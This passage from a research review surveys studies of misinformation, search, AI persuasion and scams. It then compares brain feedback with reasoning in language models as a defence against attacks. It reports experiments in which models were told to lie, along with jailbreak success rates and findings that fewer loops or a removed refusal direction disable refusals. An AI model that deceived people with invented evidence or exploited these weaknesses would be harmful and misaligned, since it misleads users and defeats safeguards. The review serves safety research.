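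| 5. Separate groups, with a record of search results | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In the experiments with separate groups, searching made people more likely to believe true articles too. This looks more like a general shift towards answering "true", a change in response bias, than a loss of ability to tell true articles from false ones. But when the same people judged an article before and after searching, belief in false articles rose more than belief in true ones. In the second experiment, 17.6 per cent of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching. That is about three times the rate at which people who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to "false" (5.8 per cent).

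The fifth experiment suggests that searching online increased belief in false articles because it led some people to unreliable sites. With participants' consent, Aslett and colleagues installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten results of each Google search. Of the people who searched about false articles, 38 per cent saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15 per cent of those who searched about true articles. Belief in false articles was higher among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable sites than among people who hadn't searched. It was no higher among people who saw only very reliable sites.

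The researchers call the underlying problem a data void, a subject on which a search finds little except low-quality sources that confirm the story. Established news organisations rarely report on an invented event, and fact-checkers may not get to it for weeks, if ever. Meanwhile, unreliable sites copy the story from one another, so a reader who finds it on four sites may mistake one repeated error for four independent confirmations.

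The words people search for can lead them into a data void. One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by COVID-19 restrictions. Of the searches for "engineered famine", 63 per cent returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Across all the false articles, about 9 per cent of searches consisted of the article's exact headline or web address. Of these, 77 per cent returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 per cent of other searches. Excluding the original article from the results reduced these figures to 57 and 18 per cent, so most of the difference remained.

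These comparisons don't prove that bad results caused the false beliefs, because the researchers didn't assign the results at random. Someone who types "engineered famine" may already be more inclined to believe that a famine was engineered. A stronger test would randomly assign people to see either reliable or unreliable links on otherwise identical search pages.

Searching doesn't always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after searching the internet, and their average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The subject alone can't explain why this result differs from those of Aslett and colleagues, because one of their experiments also concerned COVID-19. But the viewers already doubted the videos before they searched, and people who suspect a falsehood may search for different things than people who are unsure.

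### Careful thought and convincing arguments

Whether deliberation helps also depends on how strong the arguments for a false claim seem. The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, is an influential theory of when arguments change people's minds. Elaboration means thinking about the arguments themselves. People who have the time, ability and motivation to do this are persuaded more by strong arguments than by weak ones. People who are distracted or uninterested rely more on cues, such as how expert the speaker seems or how many arguments there are. In the model, these are two ends of a scale, and most situations fall between them.

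Suppose a man in a white coat sells a useless remedy and offers one feeble argument for it. A distracted customer may trust the coat, while one who thinks about the argument will probably leave. But if the seller describes an invented clinical trial in convincing detail, a customer who thinks carefully may be more persuaded than one who barely listens, because such a trial would be a good reason to buy the remedy if it were real. In the model, a strong argument is one that listeners find convincing when they think about it, whether or not it is true. By deliberating, listeners can spot a contradiction or a conclusion that doesn't follow, but they can't detect a made-up fact that they have no way to check.

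*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that arguments for false claims often look strong. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. A separate fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories as false.

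In the first experiment, arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. People rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5). However, the true side produced more large shifts in belief. Of the people who heard the case against a theory, 16 per cent moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

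Invented evidence explains much of the model's success in arguing for the false theories. In the first experiment, 26.5 per cent of its checkable claims for the theories were plainly false. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, that share fell to 5.9 per cent and the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points. Arguing against the theories still worked about as well as before. People in the first experiment read the invented evidence and were free to question it, but on average they still moved towards the false belief.

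New information did reverse the effect. At the end, Costello and colleagues told people that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than at the start. The researchers did not test whether more time to think would have been enough for people to correct themselves.

### More claims in less time

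People who spend longer with a persuasive system usually receive more arguments as well as more time to consider them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with AI models, for about nine minutes on average. For two of the models, conversations changed opinions 41 and 52 per cent more than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. A model can answer a person's objections during a conversation, so the advantage over a message may not come from length alone.

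The best predictor of persuasion was the number of factual claims a model made. Each additional claim was associated with a change in opinion of about 0.3 percentage points. The methods that produced the most claims also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Telling another model to invent information produced more false claims but didn't significantly increase persuasion, so inaccuracy doesn't seem to have been what persuaded people.

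In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then varied the flow of claims directly. They compared AI models with human persuaders, including champions of international debating competitions, in written conversations. The models changed opinions by about 14 percentage points, and the debaters by about 8. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write each 54-word reply, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second.

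In one condition, the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had extra coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Without these limits, it had beaten them by 4.1 points. Conversations had about as many exchanges with the limits as without them (6.4 compared with 6.5), but people read roughly 350 words of argument instead of 1,900 and had much longer pauses in which to think.

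The people who had pauses also had far fewer claims to consider, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the pauses protected them. Researchers could separate the two effects by delivering the same long messages with a delay before each one. If the AI has an advantage because people lack time to find objections, the delay should reduce it. If people are persuaded by the content of the claims, the delay should make little difference and might even increase the advantage.

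According to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions that people form with little thought usually fade faster, so another way to test how much people thought is to measure how long the effect lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI had kept 14 per cent of its effect and the humans 5 per cent, which gives no sign that people had thought less about what the AI told them. This is a weak test, however, because both remaining effects are small and uncertain.

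People were very bad at noticing false claims in these conversations. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Thinking longer about each claim does little to protect someone who can't tell which ones are false.

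### Quick deceptions and slow ones

Deceptions tend to weaken when people have more time to think, if those people already know something that contradicts them or can easily find it out. More time can strengthen a deception when the deceiver supplies most of what people think about, through a stream of invented facts or a web search that returns copies of the same false story. Both kinds of deception are found among scams.

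Some scammers call to say that thieves are emptying your bank account and rely on you to move the money within minutes, before you have thought about it. You may know that banks don't ask customers to do this, but fear and urgency can keep you from remembering it or ringing the bank. Banks and consumer organisations therefore advise people to stop and think before they pay, and some banks display warnings or hold suspicious payments.

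The advice to pause is sensible, but the experiments with headlines support it only indirectly. People given a six-second limit made about one extra mistake in 32 headlines. Nobody in those experiments was frightened, had savings at stake or was talking to someone who could answer objections. The benefit of a pause could be much larger for a real scam victim, or much smaller if the scammer keeps talking.

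Other frauds take weeks or months. Someone who runs a fake investment scheme can use that time to build trust, produce official-looking documents and show the victim rising profits on a website. A cautious victim may study all of this and become more confident, because all the evidence comes from the fraudster. Holding the final payment for a day would give the victim time to reconsider, but mostly with the same false evidence.

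Persuasion may also affect payments and opinions differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. How much people felt they had learned was closely related to changes in their opinions but not to whether they signed. So a scammer may not need the dense factual arguments that work best for changing political views.

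In another 2026 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to an AI model raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. When people made a new decision about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. A scammer doesn't need a lasting effect, because the victim only has to believe the story until the payment goes through. A hold on payments could help if the urge to pay fades within hours, but the experiment doesn't show how quickly the effect faded.

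A bank could test this by randomly assigning suspicious payments to one of four treatments: no intervention, a warning, a hold of several hours, or the same hold with a call from an adviser who asks what the payment is for. It should measure how much money customers lose over the following months, since a victim may try the payment again. It should also count the honest payments that customers abandon, because a warning that scares people off every payment hasn't helped them recognise fraud. If the hold works as well without the call, time to think is probably enough. If it works only with the call, victims need information from outside the scam, which seems most likely for frauds that take months.

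## Whether cortical feedback and written reasoning are the same kind of process

Cortical feedback and written reasoning both let a network of fixed size do more computation on an input than it could in one pass. Both also tend to take longer on harder inputs and to trade speed for accuracy. But resistance to attack depends on what the extra steps operate on and whether an attacker can interfere with them, and the cortex and the models differ greatly in both respects.

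### A network that stops when it is confident

The closest artificial parallel to both processes is an image classifier built by Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*. Lateral connections carry each layer's activity back into the same layer at the next time step, and the network produces a label at every step. It stops once its uncertainty falls below a threshold. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy,

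H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where each p is the probability that the network gives to one category. With two categories, entropy is 0.69 when the probabilities are equal and 0.06 when they are 99 and 1 per cent.

The network stopped early on easy photographs and ran for longer on hard ones. A stricter threshold for stopping made it slower and more accurate on average. Twenty volunteers sorted 96 pictures into living and non-living things, and they tended to take longer on the pictures that took the network more steps. One version of the network predicted their reaction times better than any feedforward network in the study, though not as well as other people's reaction times did.

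Reasoning models behave similarly in some tasks. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), harder sums took people longer and led models to write more tokens. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports that reasoning cut some kinds of error in mechanical simulations to between a third and a fifth of their level without reasoning, though some models took more than ten times as long. But according to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), higher effort settings often added a lot of reasoning for small gains in accuracy.

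Stopping at a confidence threshold is efficient for ordinary inputs but offers little protection against a good attack, because the network, like the drift-diffusion model, can become confident in a wrong answer as quickly as in a right one. The parallel therefore better explains how a system might divide its time between easy and hard inputs than how more time could make it harder to fool.

### Whether the loop itself matters

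A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps has a feedforward equivalent. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) describes how to build it by "unrolling" the loop. Suppose a network has three areas, joined by forward and backward connections, and runs for three steps. Unrolling it means making a copy of the three areas for each step and replacing each backward connection with a forward one to the next copy. The result is a deep network with nine areas and no loops, in which many connections have identical strengths.

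The two networks give the same answer to every picture, so a perturbation that fools one also fools the other. Looping therefore can't be a defence in itself, at least when the number of steps is fixed. Any protection must come from the strengths of the connections and the number of operations.

van Bergen and Kriegeskorte still think loops are important. An unrolled version of the visual cortex might need more neurons and connections than a skull can hold, and a loop can run for longer when a picture is difficult. Reusing connections also limits what a network can learn, which may help it to learn from fewer examples. These are good reasons for a brain to use loops, but none of them is specific to attacks.

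Spoerer and colleagues compared their recurrent network with an unrolled version that could learn different connection strengths for each step. The unrolled version had 212.7 million parameters instead of 28.9 million and was more accurate, but it predicted human reaction times less well. Reusing the same connections seems to have made the network's timing more human without making it better at the task. The recurrent network was also about 1.5 percentage points more accurate than a feedforward network with the same number of parameters, but it did more computation. When the researchers matched the average amount of computation, that advantage almost disappeared.

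Newer classifiers based on transformers, the design behind most language models, show a similar trade-off. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) treats a looped transformer as an ordinary one whose layers all have the same weights. *Training Crossroads for Recurrent Vision Transformers* (2026) found that, for the same amount of computation, separate layers were more accurate, while looping saved memory. A design in *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) matched a standard transformer with 73 per cent fewer parameters, but it isn't a pure loop because it adjusts its shared block at each repetition.

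### Fifteen networks and 218 people

If recurrence helps the brain with difficult pictures, recurrent networks should do better on them too. Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, tested this with objects from eight categories, such as cats, buses and bananas. They showed each object on a plain background and in 16 altered forms, with parts covered or deleted, clutter added, or fine or coarse detail scrambled. The 218 volunteers saw each picture for 50 milliseconds, followed by a mask on half the trials. The mask lowered their accuracy on the harder alterations but not significantly on the easier ones, as one would expect if the hard pictures needed feedback.

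Nine of the 15 networks were recurrent, with lateral connections, top-down connections or both, and six were feedforward. The networks had from about 4.5 million to 110 million parameters. The researchers trained them on ordinary photographs and then on the eight categories, repeating this final stage 20 times for each network.

Larger networks were more accurate (r = 0.69), and once the researchers controlled for size, recurrence made no significant difference, even on the pictures that people found hard. Recurrent networks beat the smaller feedforward networks they were based on, but feedforward networks enlarged to a similar size did about as well. Recurrence also didn't make the networks' mistakes more like people's. Among the recurrent networks, the larger ones matched people's confusions between categories less closely.

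This is useful evidence against the idea that any feedback loop makes recognition more robust, but it doesn't show that feedback is unimportant in the brain. Maniquet and colleagues read each network's answer at only one time step, so they couldn't see whether its answers improved as it ran. Fifteen networks is a small sample for separating the effects of size and recurrence, and the largest, VGG16, was also the most accurate by a wide margin. The researchers add that recurrence improves performance without adding units, the artificial counterpart of neurons, so counting units instead of parameters would make it look more useful. They also didn't train the networks on altered pictures, which might have led the loops to do something that extra layers don't.

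They did not test deliberate attacks. The closest evidence on those comes from the classifiers with feedback described earlier, whose resistance also came mostly from something other than the feedback loop.

### Time scale and medium

The cortex can recognise a difficult picture within about 200 milliseconds, while a reasoning model may write for minutes. The number of steps and what each one does matter more than the time taken, because an attack doesn't weaken merely as seconds pass. If feedback between neighbouring areas takes about 10 milliseconds, the cortex has time for perhaps a dozen exchanges after the first signals reach the top of the visual system. A reasoning model that writes a trace of 10,000 tokens makes 10,000 passes, one after another, so it has many more chances to correct an error or make a new one.

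The timing of a brain response is also less direct evidence of looping than the length of a reasoning trace. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that even a feedforward chain of real neurons needs time to settle, because electric charges and chemical signals take time to move. A late response in the monkey cortex could therefore partly reflect slow settling, whereas every extra token in a trace is another step that builds on the earlier ones.

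The medium of the extra processing has a clearer effect on robustness. Cortical activity varies continuously, so a small disturbance can grow or shrink gradually, whereas a language model has to choose a specific word at each step. Suppose an attack raises the chance that the model writes "follow" instead of "ignore" at a critical step from 10 to 20 per cent. The model still usually writes "ignore", but in one attempt out of five it writes "follow". The written word doesn't record how likely the alternative was, so later steps build on "follow" as if its probability had been 100 per cent. The small disturbance therefore causes an occasional complete failure, and an attacker who can try ten times has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

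Neurons are also noisy, and noise may sometimes help. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) reports that adding brain-like variability to the activity of image classifiers made them more resistant to attacks, and that more noise generally helped more. As with other defences that rely on randomness, these gains are convincing only if they persist under attacks that average over the noise.

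### What the attacker can reach

Someone who alters a picture can change only what reaches the eye. The change may influence every later stage of vision, but the attacker can't place a finished conclusion in the inferior temporal cortex. With a language model, the attacker's text and the model's own reasoning are words in the same sequence, so a planted sentence can look like a step in the reasoning. The experiments on exposed traces showed that outsiders can sometimes also read the model's reasoning, which has no everyday equivalent in vision.

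This difference probably affects robustness more than any other. It doesn't always favour the attacker, because a model can reject a planted sentence based on its source, while a viewer can't use that test on an adversarial pattern spread over a photo of a panda.

The brain has an advantage in gathering evidence because people can move their eyes and heads to see hidden parts of an object, while a model working on a fixed prompt can only reread it. As the earlier calculations showed, evidence that the attacker hasn't touched can overcome a bias. But someone looking around an altered photograph sees only altered pixels, so the advantage is much greater with a real object that they can walk around. A reasoning model can also search for new evidence, although each new page is another place where an attacker can plant text.

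The two processes also correct different things. Visual feedback has to identify what is in an image, such as a panda, and the correct answer doesn't depend on the viewer's instructions. A jailbroken model may recognise a request as dangerous and still fulfil it, so its reasoning has to turn that recognition into a refusal. In that case, spending more time identifying the request won't help.

### Human verbal reasoning as a closer match

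On most of these points, thinking a problem through in words is more like a reasoning model's process than the first 200 milliseconds of vision are. Such thinking takes seconds or minutes, proceeds in steps and can apply a stated rule. It can also use someone else's false claim as a premise.

There is some evidence that the same verbal problems are demanding for both people and models. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people's response times with the number of reasoning tokens models used on problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Longer questions take longer to read (r = 0.67 between length and response time), so the researchers controlled for length. The relationship between response time and token count remained highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open models. *Humans and AI respond similarly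 to task difficulty* (2025) compared response times with the length of models' reasoning on dilemmas about which online posts to remove. It warns that such correlations don't show that people and models use the same method.

The results of *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), in which people and models judged 50 invented words, also did not support a general match between how long people took and how much models wrote. One model, o4-mini, wrote more for the words that took people longer, but the results as a whole did not show that pattern. In the arithmetic study, changing the models' reasoning budget did not change how closely their effort tracked people's.

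None of these comparisons used inputs designed to deceive. Two systems can both spend more time on the same hard sums and still be fooled by different inputs. The similarity to verbal reasoning is more useful for understanding a shared weakness, which is that deliberation alone can't expose an invented fact.

### Whether the written steps cause the answer

If extra activity in the cortex helps recognition, it almost certainly influences what the person perceives. A reasoning trace, however, might be plausible but have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites research in which reasoning models that had relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time.

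Jia and Mu tested how much a wrong step affects what follows. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, changed one step of its written solution, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. In some cases they altered a number, and in others they confidently stated a wrong answer. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer.

| Model | School mathematics | Multiple-choice knowledge | Harder reasoning |
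|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama were easier to mislead on tasks that were harder for them. The type of change doesn't explain this, because Gemma went wrong 3.9 per cent of the time on school mathematics and 64.5 per cent on long arithmetic expressions, even though the researchers changed numbers in both. DeepSeek, the only one of the three trained specifically to reason, was much more resistant and showed no steady trend with difficulty. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning models often detect errors inserted into their traces.

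The percentages for harder reasoning are probably too high. When two people checked a random sample by hand, they found that errors had spread in 24 per cent of the harder reasoning cases, compared with 44 per cent under the automatic labels. They found 15 per cent for multiple-choice knowledge and none for school mathematics, so the order of the tasks stayed the same. All three models were small, and the researchers changed only one step at a time.

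On easy problems, Gemma usually ignored the altered step and continued with the correct reasoning. Jia and Mu call such written steps "decorative", but that may go too far. A model that ignores one bad step still writes further steps, and its answer may depend on them. The experiment shows how much a mistake affects the rest of the solution, which doesn't establish whether the model needs the trace as a whole.

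A reasoning trace can make an answer more robust only if the answer depends on it, but that dependence also lets a planted step corrupt the answer. These results suggest that the risk is greatest near the limit of a model's ability, where the model can follow a line of reasoning but has trouble checking it.

### Models that loop without writing words

Looped language models fall between cortical feedback and written reasoning. They run their internal activity through the same block of layers several times before producing each word. The extra processing is continuous and unwritten, as in the cortex, but the input is text and the task may involve following a rule. The best-studied family, Ouro, has models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that normally run four loops.

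*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro and reported its first safety results. On 330 harmful requests, Ouro's answers became less harmful as the number of loops rose from one to eight, even though training had used only four.

In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) cut one 1.4-billion-parameter version from four loops to two, as a company might do to save money. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 77.5 to 69.2 per cent, while the share of harmful requests it helped with rose from 3.8 to 20.5 per cent.

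The model could still recognise harm after a single loop. A simple classifier reading its internal activity at that point could rank a harmful request above a harmless one about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent after all four loops. The later loops mainly turned this recognition into a refusal. In a related model running all four loops, removing one pattern of activity associated with refusal cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95 to 13 per cent. This supports the distinction between correcting a percept and obeying a rule, since recognition came before obedience in these models.

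Those tests used plain requests. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) added jailbreaks in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*. They used three automated methods to build attacks against the model's output after one, two, three and four loops, then tried every attack at all four depths. The table gives average attack success rates for the original models.

| Model and type of request | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
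|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, plain | 25.9% | 39.3% | 26.9% | 24.4% |
| Ouro-1.4B, jailbreak | 29.9% | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B, plain | 41.1% | 21.7% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Ouro-2.6B, jailbreak | 48.1% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 71.5% |

Both models were least vulnerable to jailbreaks after one loop. This is the clearest sign so far that internal processing can help with ordinary harmful requests but not with attacks designed to succeed. It is less certain how much the additional loops increased vulnerability. After only one loop, a model may fail to give harmful help because it can't write a useful answer. In Azizi and colleagues' tests of one small version, only 98 of 260 one-loop answers to harmful requests were coherent enough to score. The averages also include attacks built for a different number of loops than the one being tested, and these may transfer better among the later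 loops than back to the first. It would be fairer to test each number of loops only with attacks built for it.

The design of the loop also affects how well a model withstands noise in its internal activity. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, compared eight models. Some, including Ouro, receive the prompt once and carry it forward only in their internal activity. Others receive it again at every loop. The researchers added random noise to the activity at the start of the loop. Noise four times as large as the activity made the first group produce broken or unrelated text, while noise fifty times as large barely affected the second.

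That resilience is unlikely to extend to attacks on the prompt. The second group normally starts from random activity, so its training prepared it for this kind of noise, and the prompt stayed intact. If an attacker had altered the prompt, every loop would have received the altered version, much as an adversarial picture stays in view.

Olszowiec and colleagues also found that harder mathematics problems barely changed how the internal activity developed, so the models didn't appear to do more work on them. Each model ran a fixed number of loops in these tests, but Azizi and colleagues found that Ouro's rule for stopping early gave harmful and harmless requests almost the same number of loops. Looping therefore doesn't guarantee the flexible use of time that makes the comparison with the brain attractive.

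Training made a larger difference. Azizi and colleagues gave Huginn, a looped model, safety training in which the number of loops was chosen at random. It helped with at most 4.0 per cent of harmful requests at every setting from 1 to 32 loops, compared with up to 19.4 per cent after standard safety training. Wang and colleagues trained the Ouro models at several loop counts together and added a direct connection from an earlier loop to later ones. This lowered the average success of jailbreaks from 50.4 to 4.6 per cent on the smaller model and from 65.7 to 9.9 per cent on the larger. However, they reused the same attacks on every trained version, so an attacker who designed new ones for the improved models might do considerably better.
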